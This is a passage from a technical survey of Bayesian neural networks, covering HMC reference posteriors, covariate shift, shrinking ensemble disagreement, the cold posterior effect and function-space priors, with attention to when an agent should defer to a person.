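| One ordinary network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 0.190 | 71.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 0.136 | 75.4 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 0.115 | 77.0 |
| Langevin sampling | 89.3 | 91.5 | 0.110 | 78.8 |
| Cyclical Langevin sampling | 89.6 | 92.7 | 0.099 | 76.4 |

The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined. With all three chains combined, HMC had the best accuracy and likelihood on all three datasets, at the temperature that Bayes' rule prescribes. Its calibration was no better than most other methods'. The ordinary network was very overconfident, while the rest were slightly underconfident. The ensemble and mean-field inference were the best calibrated.

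Of the methods that use more than one network, mean-field inference was the furthest from HMC. Izmailov and colleagues write that the ensemble was closer to HMC than plain Langevin sampling in total variation, but in their figures it is slightly further away. They compared SWAG with HMC only on five small regression datasets, and by test scores rather than by how similar the predictions were. HMC usually scored better, though on one dataset SWAG had a slightly lower error but a much worse likelihood.

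Both measures of closeness use averaged predictions, so they don't measure the spread that an agent needs. The best evidence on deference is a test with unfamiliar images, which also used the confidence of the averaged prediction. HMC was less confident about a house number than about a CIFAR-10 photograph 88.1 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for the ensemble. When CIFAR-100 photographs replaced the house numbers, the figures were 85.7 and 85.3 percent. These gains are small for 60 million passes, and a specialised detector reached 99.1 percent with house numbers and 88.2 percent with CIFAR-100.

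HMC was the most accurate method on clean photographs, but on corrupted ones it was surprisingly no better than a single ordinary network (last column of the table).

### Whether the chains converged

HMC reaches the exact posterior only if it runs long enough, and no test can prove that it has. Izmailov and colleagues concede that a sampler may never reach the region that contains most of the posterior. Their main check, R̂, compares the variance of a quantity across all the chains with its average variance within one chain. A value near 1 means a single chain varies about as much as all of them do. R̂ was below 1.1 for about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on film reviews. It was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space.

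Disagreement between chains about predictions is more serious than disagreement about weights, which may be harmless because different weights can compute the same function. One chain gave a different label from the other two on 6 percent of clean photographs and 14 percent of corrupted ones, which fits what Sharma and colleagues found when they examined the same chains. Some of this disagreement may come from having only 240 samples per chain. Even so, the distance between HMC's own chains (0.074) is not much smaller than the distance from HMC to the best sampler that uses less compute (0.099), so HMC can't serve as a precise reference for methods that come even closer to it.

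A NeurIPS competition in 2021 nevertheless made closeness to HMC the goal. *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022) explains that the organisers judged entries by how faithfully they reproduced Bayesian inference, with HMC samples computed on hundreds of TPUs as the reference. The organisers argued that a method that gets the inference right should be reliable on many tasks, while a good test score may be specific to one task. But a method that reproduced the posterior perfectly would also reproduce its errors on corrupted images. In the table, cyclical Langevin sampling is closer to HMC than plain Langevin sampling but less accurate on those images.

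### A weight that the data never touch

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, attribute the problem to weights that the training data don't determine. Their proof concerns the exact posterior, so it doesn't depend on whether the chains converged.

For example, a network might be trained to read handwritten digits from images in which one corner pixel is always black, with value 0. A weight w connects that pixel to a hidden unit.

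1. In training, the network always multiplies w by 0. No value of w changes any prediction, so the likelihood is the same for all of them.
2. If w is independent of the other weights under the prior, Bayes' rule gives it a posterior identical to its prior.
3. Each posterior sample therefore has a random value of w, while weight decay takes the MAP value to 0.
4. In use, noise brightens the corner pixel. Each sampled network adds a random amount to the hidden unit's input, and the MAP network adds nothing.

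One such pixel does little harm, but digit images have many. If 100 of them take the value 1 and the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3, their total contribution has a standard deviation of 3. Averaging over samples doesn't cancel this contribution, because a ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. A unit that should output 1 would output about 1.8 on average. In a model that is linear in its weights, the contributions would cancel, and the average prediction would equal the MAP network's.

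The same thing happens if the training inputs obey any fixed linear relation, for example if two features always add up to 1. Convolutional networks, which apply one small filter all over an image, have the problem if the patches the filter covers obey such a relation. To test the theory, Izmailov and colleagues added noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This hurt the HMC average but hardly affected the MAP network. Noise along the 50 most variable directions affected both about equally.

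On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 photographs, the HMC average was right 44 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for the MAP network, although HMC was more than 5 points better on clean photographs. When convolutional digit classifiers were tested on house numbers, HMC did almost 20 points worse than MAP. HMC did relatively well on digits that had been rotated, stretched or shifted. Izmailov and colleagues attribute this to the fact that such changes mostly preserve the linear relations.

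Ensembles avoid the problem because each member is close to a MAP solution, and SWAG and dropout also build on ordinary training. The protection comes mainly from weight decay, since without it the unused weights would stay at their random starting values.

The training data doesn't show what a bright corner pixel means, and the approximations are more accurate here partly because they leave out that ignorance. An agent that must label every image is better off with the MAP network. An agent that can ask for help may prefer the random weights if they make the samples disagree enough for it to ask about the corrupted images. The accuracy figures don't show whether the samples disagree that much.

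The remedy that Izmailov and colleagues propose is a prior under which such weights are small. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the first-layer weights get a Gaussian prior with covariance

αΣ + εI

where α sets the overall scale and ε is a small positive number. Along any direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only ε. The prior uses the training inputs but not their labels. It made HMC competitive with deep ensembles, with the largest gains on noisy images and on images from a different source. It didn't help much with a convolutional network on digits until they added a second change to the prior, and on CIFAR-10 photographs with altered contrast HMC was still worse than MAP.

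With this prior, an agent that defers would have no warning if the new direction turned out to be relevant. In the two-weight example, the prior would reduce the variance at the unseen input (1, 1) from 3.8 to 2ε. With ε at 0.01, that is 0.02, a tenth of the exact posterior's variance at the familiar input (1, −1). However, the agent would make better guesses about corrupted inputs if the new direction was irrelevant.

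### Disagreement that shrinks as networks grow

Increasing a network's size causes a different problem. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) expected mutual information to fall with more training data and rise with more weights, since a bigger network can fit the same data in more ways. They trained ensembles of ten networks with two hidden layers, and dropout networks with a rate of 0.5 and 30 passes per prediction, varying both the width and the number of training examples.

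On handwritten digits, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got wider. On CIFAR-10, it was low in large networks trained on few images, where a peak had been expected. This region is called the hole. Accuracy did not reveal it, because larger networks were somewhat more accurate than small ones trained on the same data.

In the hole, the networks disagreed less about house numbers than about CIFAR-10 photographs, so ranking images by mutual information was worse than chance at detecting the unfamiliar house numbers. The same happened in small networks trained on many images. In either case, an agent using the ranking would refer familiar photographs to a person and handle the house numbers itself. Large networks trained on plenty of data still detected house numbers well.

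Fellaji and Pennerath give no cause for the hole, but part of it may come from how they trained the networks. Every CIFAR-10 network made 200 passes over its data, so those with few images also got far fewer updates, and networks that have learned little may all give similarly vague predictions. Consistent with this guess, the mutual information of their ensemble of deeper convolutional networks rose with the number of images up to about 1,000 and only then began to fall.

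*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation that starts with explicit ensembles. Suppose half of all trained networks give an input a probability of 0.99 and half give 0.01. The variance between single networks is 0.24, but the variance between the averages of ensembles is only about 0.024 for ensembles of ten networks and 0.004 for ensembles of 64. The networks inside each ensemble still disagree as much as before, but averaging hides this disagreement. Kirsch saw this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As the ensembles got larger, mutual information on house numbers collapsed and detection slowly got worse.

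Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network does something similar internally, because each output combines many hidden units. An ensemble of wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles. In support, Kirsch reports that mutual information fell as digit classifiers got wider, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Splitting large networks into varied sub-networks also recovered some of the lost disagreement, even in modern vision models. Kirsch accepts that other explanations could fit these results.

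Kirsch also makes a weaker argument, which takes the theory of infinitely wide networks to imply that training leads to the same function from every random start. But *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction for Over-Parameterized Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, under a standard random initialisation, a very wide network's final predictions still depend on the function it computed before training. Exact inference does not remove the uncertainty either, since the predictions of Foong and colleagues' infinitely wide network were still uncertain in the gap between its data.

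### When low disagreement is correct

Low disagreement is correct if the data determine the right function, however many weights the network has. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) shows that the weights can remain uncertain even then. The analysis covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, including those with more units than the true function needs.

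Suppose the true function needs one unit, with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. Two units can compute the same function together if both weights of one are √c and both weights of the other are √(1 − c). For a positive input x, they contribute cx and (1 − c)x, which add up to x for any c between 0 and 1, so no amount of data can determine c. The squares of the four weights always add up to 2, so a Gaussian prior doesn't favour any value of c either. With five inputs and two such units, Rügamer's formula gives c a standard deviation of about 0.19. In experiments with up to 16,384 examples, the posterior samples closely followed the predicted distributions.

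Extra weights can therefore add uncertainty about the weights without adding any to the predictions, which undermines Fellaji and Pennerath's expectation that larger networks should disagree more. Rügamer counts the leftover weight uncertainty as epistemic, but Young points out that it never affects the predictions, which are what people act on. It does affect methods that use the weights directly. In an experiment where a network learned tasks in sequence, the leftover variance distorted the estimates of which weights were important, and correcting for it helped the network adapt. This variance probably also accounts for some of the disagreement in weights between the HMC chains.

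None of this justifies the hole. Rügamer's result describes the limit of unlimited data, whereas the networks that showed the hole had seen few images and were less uncertain about unfamiliar ones than about familiar ones. Fellaji and Pennerath had no exact posterior to compare with, but ensembles and dropout are more likely to be the cause than Bayes' rule. Papamarkou and colleagues draw a broader conclusion, citing Kirsch for the view that distributions over weights can be a poor way to represent epistemic uncertainty in very large models.

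The practical effect of the shrinkage depends on how the agent uses the score. In Kirsch's digit experiment, wider networks had lower mutual information on every kind of input but were slightly better at telling pictures of clothing from digits. An agent that asks for help on a fixed share of its cases would do no worse with the wider network. An agent that kept a threshold tuned on the narrower network would ask for help less often, even if it knew no more than before.

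## The cold posterior debate

Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC on the posterior exactly as Bayes' rule defines it. Many other researchers sharpen the posterior first, because the sharper version often predicts better on test data. They do this by tempering, which raises the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. A temperature below 1 gives a cold posterior, and the improvement in predictions is called the cold posterior effect. Sharpening also makes an agent more certain without any new data.

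### Cooling the whole posterior or only the likelihood

The cold posterior tempers both parts of Bayes' rule:

p_T(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)^(1/T)

At T = 0.1, the agent reasons as if it had seen every training example ten times. A Gaussian prior also shrinks to a tenth of its variance. The other version tempers the likelihood alone and leaves the prior as it was:

p(D | w)^(1/T) p(w)

Variational methods temper only the likelihood when they give the KL term a weight below 1. Aitchison (2020), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, points out that with Gaussian priors, this differs from cooling the whole posterior only in the prior's variance. Cooling the whole posterior to temperature T with a prior variance of 1 is the same as tempering the likelihood alone to that temperature with a prior variance of T.

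This difference matters most where the agent has no data. For the linear unit with two correlated weights, T = 0.1 gives these output variances:

| Input | Ordinary posterior | Whole posterior cooled | Likelihood alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), never seen | 3.8 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| (1, −1), seen often | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.021 |

In a linear model with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, cooling the whole posterior to temperature T keeps the mean and multiplies every variance by T. At T = 0.1, each standard deviation falls to 0.32 of its original value, even for an input like (1, 1) that the agent knows nothing about.

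The ranking of inputs doesn't change, so an agent that refers a fixed share of its cases would refer the same ones. But a pessimistic agent may choose differently. In the earlier choice between A and B, cooling to T = 0.1 raises A's 5 percent quantile from 3.4 to 7.9 and B's from 6.4 to 7.5, so the agent takes A instead of B.

The effect on Cohen and Hutter's agent would be far larger. If the pessimistic copy of the true world-model has a thousandth of the true model's prior weight, cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.1 reduces the ratio of their posterior weights from 10^−3 to 10^−30. Tempering the likelihood alone leaves the ratio at 10^−3, because both models have predicted the data equally well.

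### The finding that started the debate

In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020), Wenzel, Roth and colleagues used Langevin sampling with small batches of data to sample the weights of two networks at many temperatures, cooling the whole posterior. A 20-layer classifier for CIFAR-10 was 88.2 percent accurate at T = 1, compared with 92.2 percent for a single ordinarily trained network. Accuracy and likelihood were clearly better below T = 0.1, and even at T = 0.0001 the averaged predictions were better than the ordinary network's. On film reviews, the other network was 82.0 percent accurate at T = 1 and did best between about T = 0.01 and T = 0.2. Cooling improved calibration on both tasks.

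If the data come from the assumed model and prior, and the sampling is accurate, T = 1 must give the best predictions on average. Wenzel and colleagues checked this with artificial data from small networks whose weights they drew from the prior, and T = 1 was best. So if a lower temperature predicts better on real data, the prior or the likelihood must be wrong, or the sampling inaccurate. They questioned the use of approximating the posterior more accurately if the exact posterior predicts poorly. They also knew of no published Bayesian deep learning that performed well at T = 1. Earlier papers had often lowered the temperature without drawing attention to it, in one case because of a programming mistake.

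They found little evidence that inaccurate sampling caused the cold posterior effect. Their sampler agreed closely with HMC on the small networks, and changing the batch size on the real tasks didn't remove the effect. A shortage of samples didn't explain it either. For CIFAR-10 at T = 1, they estimated that unlimited sampling would only reduce the negative log-likelihood from 0.358 to 0.341, which was still worse than the values at low temperatures.

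### Augmented images

Izmailov and colleagues attribute the cold posterior effect to data augmentation, the random altering of training images. When they reran Wenzel and colleagues' code without augmentation, the effect disappeared. Wenzel and colleagues' results without augmentation or batch normalisation are similar. Accuracy was 87.1 percent at T = 1 and 87.8 percent at the best lower temperature, and the likelihoods were almost identical.

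Data augmentation could cause the effect by miscounting the data. The log-likelihood of an image becomes an average over its altered versions, so all the versions together count as one observation. *Can a Confident Prior Replace a Cold Posterior?* (Marek, Paige and Izmailov, 2024) credits Kapoor and colleagues (2022) with showing that this undercounts the data and leads to underfitting. If the versions of one image were worth three separate images, tempering the likelihood at T = 1/3 would correct the count. The right number is hard to know because the versions aren't independent.

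Other experiments suggest that augmentation is only part of the explanation. *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect* (Nabarro, Ganev and colleagues, 2021) treated augmentation in a more principled way, and according to Marek and colleagues the effect remained. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (Noci, Roth and colleagues, 2021) found that augmentation can produce the effect but is not necessary for it. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022), augmentation made the effect slightly weaker.

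The results on film reviews are harder to reconcile, because neither group augmented the reviews. HMC gave the best accuracy and likelihood at T = 1, while Wenzel and colleagues found that cooling helped. The disagreement might be explained by the different samplers or by the prior variance, which was 1/40 in the HMC study and 1 in the study by Wenzel and colleagues.

### Labels cleaner than the model expects

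A regression model has a noise variance that the user can set, but the standard likelihood for classification has no such setting. Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, argue that common priors therefore imply much more label noise than benchmark datasets contain. A CIFAR-10 photograph, for example, would almost certainly get the same label if someone relabelled it. Adlam and colleagues found the cold posterior effect on CIFAR-10 even with a Gaussian process that corresponds to an infinitely wide network, so the effect doesn't depend on the difficulty of sampling a network's weights.

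They demonstrated the mechanism in a regression problem where the true noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Test likelihood was best at T = 1 when the model assumed the correct value, at T below 1 when it assumed 1, and at T above 1 when it assumed 0.01.

Cooling is a poor way for an agent to correct this error, because it also reduces epistemic uncertainty. In the regression problem, lowering the assumed noise variance from 1 to its true value of 0.01 requires T = 0.01. That temperature also divides the variance far from the data by 100, although that variance was already correct. Setting the noise variance directly would leave the agent as uncertain about unfamiliar inputs as it should be.

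Aitchison traces the clean labels to how people build datasets. Suppose S people label each image independently, and the dataset includes only images on which all of them agree. The probability that they all choose label y is

p(y | x, w)^S

which is the ordinary likelihood tempered at T = 1/S. Aitchison tested this theory in several ways. About 50 people had labelled each of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, so Aitchison trained networks on those images. With one label per image the cold posterior effect was strong, but with all 50 labels it almost vanished. This result is close to automatic, since 50 labels multiply the log-likelihood by about 50, much as cooling does. Aitchison accepts this and replies that Bayes' rule requires a model to use all the labels.

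The other tests don't have this weakness. Aitchison compared two sets of galaxy photographs, one on which volunteers mostly agreed and one chosen at random. Cooling changed the test error by a factor of about three on the first set and by only about 20 percent on the second. On CIFAR-10, adding random errors to the labels removed the cold posterior effect and eventually reversed it.

The main objection to explaining the cold posterior effect by curated labels is that HMC showed no such effect on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, although the labels were just as clean. Noci and colleagues also found no effect when they curated only the training set, but they did find one when they curated the test set as well. Likewise, in Aitchison's simulations the best temperature stayed near 1 when the test set included the inputs on which labellers disagreed. An agent that reads eye scans will meet ambiguous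 scans too, and a temperature tuned on a test set without them could make the agent too confident about the cases it most needs to refer.

### Poor priors and underfitting

Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the prior caused the cold posterior effect. When they drew image classifiers from the prior, each one assigned most of the training images to just a few classes. But changing the prior's variance didn't remove the effect. Noci and colleagues found that the effect grew stronger as they reduced the amount of data, which gives the prior more influence. Fortuin and colleagues (2021) reported that priors with heavier tails or correlated weights can improve predictions.

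The HMC results weaken this explanation, because accuracy on film reviews varied little with the prior. It was 86.6 percent with a Gaussian prior, 86.3 percent with a mixture of Gaussians and 86.9 percent with a logistic prior. A poor prior also doesn't always favour cooling. In *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026), the best temperature for a Bayesian generative network was below 1 with a narrow prior and above 1 with a wide one.

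A more general account says that the ordinary posterior underfits whenever cooling helps. Zhang and colleagues proposed it in 2023, and the thesis *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) develops it. One way to see the argument is to temper the likelihood alone and write β for 1/T. The average fit to the training data then changes with β at the rate

d/dβ E[log p(D | w)] = Var[log p(D | w)]

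where both the average and the variance are over the tempered posterior. A variance is never negative, so cooling can't make this fit worse. If cooling also improves predictions on test data, the ordinary posterior fitted both sets less well than it could have.

The thesis concludes that the effect requires both underfitting and a wrong prior or likelihood. A wrong model alone isn't enough, because it can also cause overfitting. This account is convincing, but it doesn't identify what causes the underfitting, which could be undercounted images, overstated label noise or an overly strong prior.

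### Whether a cold posterior is an ordinary posterior for another model

In 2020, Wilson and Izmailov argued that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different likelihood, p(y | x, w)^(1/T). Wenzel and colleagues replied that this isn't a valid likelihood for a classifier, because its probabilities don't add up to 1. If a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, then at T = 0.5 they become 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to 0.52. Rescaling them to fix this introduces a term that depends on the weights, so the result is no longer the cold posterior.

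Wenzel and colleagues considered assigning the missing 0.48 to an extra outcome, but rejected this as un-Bayesian because that outcome can never occur. In Aitchison's theory, the extra outcome is disagreement between labellers. If two people label the image independently with these probabilities, there is a 0.48 chance that they disagree and the image never enters the dataset. A full treatment would also need the discarded images, which nobody has, so the match with a cold posterior is only approximate. For Gaussian process regression, Adlam and colleagues show that every tempered posterior is an exact posterior under a rescaled prior and noise variance.

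Marek and colleagues looked for a prior that would do the same job in classification. A wide prior on the weights doesn't work. It produces confident networks before training, but at T = 1 the posterior had low confidence on the training images whatever the prior's width. They therefore multiplied the usual prior by a term that depends directly on the network's predictions for each training image:

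(largest predicted probability)^(1/T − 1)

This prior, combined with the ordinary likelihood, gives the cold likelihood on every image the network classifies correctly. With the probabilities above and T = 0.5, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if the first label is correct. If the second label is correct, the product is 0.24, compared with 0.16 under the cold likelihood. The product and the cold likelihood converge as T approaches zero. But the prior creates so many local peaks in the posterior that their sampler didn't work with it.

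The practical alternative, DirClip, rewards very small predicted probabilities and caps the reward to keep the distribution valid. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, it raised test accuracy at T = 1 from 89 percent to almost 94 percent, nearly matching a cold posterior. With its stronger settings, sampling had to start from a network that already classified every training image correctly. From a random start, accuracy fell to 10 percent, the level of guessing.

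These results show that a network can predict well on CIFAR-10 without tempering, but not that its epistemic uncertainty is right, because Marek and colleagues designed their priors to make the network confident on its training images and judged those priors mainly by accuracy.

### Choosing a temperature for an agent

The cold posterior effect is well established for image classifiers with augmented data and standard priors, but it isn't a general property of exact posteriors. Aitchison and Marek et al. both expect it to have several causes. How much each cause contributes in a given network is unsettled, and *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to question both priors and inference methods.

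Users commonly choose the temperature that gives the best likelihood on held-out data, but that likelihood may barely depend on the temperature. *Priors Matter* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning, cites a proof that tempering doesn't change predictive performance under several conditions, including a large sample. If the noise variance is 1 and the epistemic variance is 0.01, cooling to T = 0.1 while keeping the noise fixed changes the total variance from 1.01 to 1.001. If 1.01 was the correct variance, the average log-likelihood falls by about 0.00002 nats per example, which is too little to detect with a test set of ordinary size. But the epistemic variance falls tenfold, and a pessimistic agent or one with a fixed threshold would act on that number.

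The best temperature can also differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (2026) shows that cooling can make a mean-field approximation match the exact posterior's predictions, while unfamiliar inputs may need a temperature above 1. In the two-weight example, the mean-field variance is 0.38 at both inputs. Matching the exact posterior's variance requires T = 0.53 at the familiar input, where that variance is 0.2, and T = 10 at the unseen input, where it is 3.8. Tuning T on a test set of familiar inputs would favour 0.53, which leaves the variance at the unseen input 19 times too small.

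Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling made HMC's predictions much more robust to noise in the test images. This is probably because cooling the whole posterior shrinks the weights that the training data don't constrain, but it may also remove disagreement between sampled networks that would have prompted an agent to ask for help.

A temperature tuned for test likelihood is therefore a poor basis for deciding when to defer, except perhaps for an agent that defers a fixed share of its cases. Such an agent needs only to rank cases by uncertainty, but cooling is certain to preserve that ranking only in simple cases such as the linear model. In a classifier, cooling can change the ranking because it changes the predicted label noise as well as the disagreement. It is probably safer to correct how the likelihood models label noise where possible, and to choose the temperature and any threshold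 by the errors and deferrals they produce on a test set that includes ambiguous and unfamiliar cases.

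## Priors over weights and priors over functions

Most of the methods above use independent Gaussian priors on the weights. Adlam and colleagues point out that researchers often choose these Gaussians to match the schemes for setting a network's random starting weights, which were developed by trial and error to make training easy. Such priors were not chosen to describe which functions are plausible. Yet every setting of the weights computes some function, so a prior over weights is also a prior over functions, which are what the agent acts on.

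### What a deep ReLU prior assumes

Take a wide, fully connected ReLU network without biases, with weight variances that keep the signal the same size from layer to layer. Draw its weights from the prior and give it two images that have no bright pixel in common. If the correlation between the two signals at one layer is cos θ, then at the next layer it is

(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) / π

The images start with a correlation of zero, and each layer raises it. The last column of the table gives the chance that a yes-or-no classifier drawn from this prior gives both images the same label:

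| Hidden layers | Correlation between outputs | Same label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 60 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 71 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 84 |

So before seeing any data, an agent with a deep network expects unrelated images to have the same label, and a deeper network makes this expectation stronger. This is probably part of why the classifiers that Wenzel and colleagues drew from their prior put most images into just a few classes.

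The prior also determines how noisy the agent expects labels to be. In a two-class example from Adlam and colleagues, where each output has a prior variance of 1,000, two labels for the same image still differ 2 percent of the time. With a variance of 1, they would differ about 36 percent of the time.

### The infinite-width limit

Each output of a wide layer is a sum of many small independent contributions, so it is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem. Neal showed in 1996 that the prior of a network with one hidden layer converges to a Gaussian process as the width grows. According to Coker and colleagues, later work extended this to deep networks and, for regression, to the exact posterior.

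A Gaussian process is defined by a mean function and a kernel k(x, x′), which is the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. The depth, the activation function and the weight variances together fix the kernel. If X stands for the training inputs and σ² for the noise variance, the epistemic variance at a new input x is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) [k(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the amount the data remove from it. If x is uncorrelated with every training input, the second term is zero and only the prior variance remains. In the linear unit with two correlated weights, the variance of 3.8 at the unseen input (1, 1) was the prior variance.

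The training labels don't appear in the formula, so the kernel and the noise level determine, before anyone collects a label, which inputs will count as unfamiliar and how uncertain the agent will be about them. An agent that defers on unfamiliar inputs therefore relies on a choice of kernel and noise level that most users make by default.

### Exact inference need not flag unfamiliar inputs

D'Angelo and Henning argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) that even exact inference gives no general reason to expect high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose an agent considers only two functions, which differ at every input. Once the data rule one out, the agent has no uncertainty at any input, including those where it has no data.

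A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so its behaviour depends on the kernel. The squared-exponential (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), behaves as an agent would want, because the prior variance is 1 everywhere and each training example reduces it only within a distance of roughly l. D'Angelo and Henning note that the remaining uncertainty is, loosely, a constant minus an estimate of how common such inputs were in training. The ReLU kernel's prior variance, by contrast, depends on the size of the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no relation between its covariance and the distance between inputs.

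A single training example is enough to show the difference. Suppose the training input is a vector of length 1, the noise variance is 0.01 and the RBF kernel has l = 0.5. The ReLU network has one hidden layer and no biases. The unfamiliar inputs are at right angles to the training input:

| Input | Variance, RBF kernel | Variance, ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| The training input | 0.010 | 0.010 |
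| Unfamiliar, length 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Unfamiliar, length 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.009 |

With the ReLU kernel, the agent would refer the training input to a person before it referred the small, unfamiliar input. Biases keep the prior variance above a minimum, but the variance still grows with the size of the input. An agent that reads eye scans might therefore treat an underexposed scan as familiar just because its pixels are dark.

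The infinite-width results seem to carry over to ordinary networks. D'Angelo and Henning sampled finite networks with HMC on a two-dimensional problem, and even at moderate widths the uncertainty resembled that of the matching Gaussian process. They also did exact inference with an infinitely wide ReLU network on pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 training images per pair. The most uncertain test digit got a much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. This shows that uncertainty can be higher for a familiar kind of image than for an unfamiliar one, but not how often that happens.

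Changing the architecture can help. A network with cosine activations has a kernel close to the RBF one, and in two dimensions its uncertainty rose away from the data as it should. The scale of the weight prior matters too. In a one-dimensional regression, D'Angelo and Henning compared two priors, one whose variance shrinks as the network gets wider and one whose variance doesn't. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainties away from the data were very different, so a test set drawn from the same source as the training data would be a poor way to choose between them.

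They also argue that a prior which improves predictions can make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect. On data from a periodic function, a periodic kernel had about half the test error of the RBF kernel (0.014 against 0.029), but its uncertainty stayed low far from the data. This is a fault only if the agent's job is to spot unusual inputs. If the function is periodic, the agent can predict its values far from the data and has no need to ask. If it isn't, the agent's predictions there will be wrong even though its uncertainty is low.

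### Comparing functions instead of weights

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*, put the prior on functions directly. They keep a network with a mean-field Gaussian over its weights but change the penalty in the evidence lower bound, so that training maximises

E_q[log p(D | f)] − KL(q(f) ‖ p(f))

Here q(f) is the distribution over functions that the network produces. The prior p(f) can be any distribution that functions can be sampled from, such as a Gaussian process with a periodic kernel. The divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum, or least upper bound, of the divergences between their values at finite sets of inputs. Nobody can check every finite set, so the user has to choose the inputs at which to compare the functions.

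Sun and colleagues first searched for the inputs with the largest divergence. These tended to lie near the training data, so nothing made the network follow the prior elsewhere. The researchers then switched to a batch of training examples plus random points from a box around the data, extended on each side by half its width.

With 20 noisy points from a sine wave and a periodic prior, the network continued the wave almost as an exact Gaussian process did, though with slightly less uncertainty. Bayes by Backprop could not fit the points. The new method also had better test likelihoods on four of five small regression datasets. On the yacht dataset, the average log-likelihood rose from −2.41 to −1.03, while on wine quality it fell from −0.98 to −1.04. On five larger datasets, the new method was better on two, worse on two and level on one.

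The user must fit the prior before training the network. For the larger datasets, fitting the prior took 10,000 steps and training the network took 80,000. Each training step compared functions at 500 training inputs and 5 or 50 random ones. Sun and colleagues kept the small datasets below 2,000 examples so that they could fit the Gaussian process exactly, which takes time that grows with the cube of the number of examples.

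The estimated uncertainty also depends on the batch size. To limit overfitting, Sun and colleagues divide the KL term by the number of examples in a batch, not the number in the whole dataset. The objective is then a lower bound on the evidence for one batch, a limitation that *Scalable Uncertainty for Computer Vision with Functional Variational Inference* (2020) also acknowledges in its version for images. Maximising this bound pulls the network towards the posterior that each batch would give separately. With batches of 500, the variance near the data should therefore end up about as large as if the agent had seen only 500 examples, even if it has seen 200,000. A pessimistic agent would then be needlessly cautious about familiar inputs.

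### When the divergence is infinite

A more basic problem is that the objective can be infinite if the prior is a Gaussian process. For example, the model f(x) = wx outputs w at x = 1 and 2w at x = 2, so the pair of outputs always lies on one line in the plane. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel spreads its probability over the whole plane and gives that line zero probability. KL(q ‖ p) is infinite whenever q gives positive probability to a set that has zero probability under p, so it is infinite here for any distribution over w.

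Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020) prove in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* that the divergence between a neural network and a Gaussian process is infinite for nearly every network in use, because a network has a finite number of weights and the Gaussian process doesn't. The divergence is also infinite between two ReLU networks with one hidden layer if their widths differ. They add that a network can still approximate a Gaussian process well, but the divergence can't measure how well.

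The divergence can be finite at a small number of inputs. In the one-weight model, it is finite at one input and infinite at two. A network with thousands of weights can have a finite divergence at a few hundred inputs, which is why training can work. But the value depends on how many inputs the user chooses, and it has no finite limit as the user adds more.

The difficulty disappears if the prior and the approximation use the same architecture. Burt and colleagues show that the divergence between functions is then at most the divergence between weights. It can be smaller because many weight settings compute the same function, and differences between those settings do not affect the divergence between functions.

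They also tested how close this kind of training comes to the exact posterior, using linear regression on fixed features, where the exact posterior is known. Comparing functions at a limited number of inputs led to some overfitting, as expected, because a finite set underestimates the full divergence. New random inputs at every step worked better than a fixed set, and Sun and colleagues' gradient estimator made the results worse. The test left out the heavier KL weight that Sun and colleagues use against overfitting, so it is a somewhat unfavorable test of their full method.

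Later papers change the divergence or restrict the approximation. *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) uses the Wasserstein distance, but its objective is no longer equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the true posterior. *Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) keeps a modified form of the KL divergence. *Approximating Measures on Function Spaces* (2026) requires the approximating family to be compatible with a reference distribution over functions. It notes that samplers face a similar requirement, since those designed for a fixed number of dimensions often get worse as the function is represented more finely.

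### A tractable version for images

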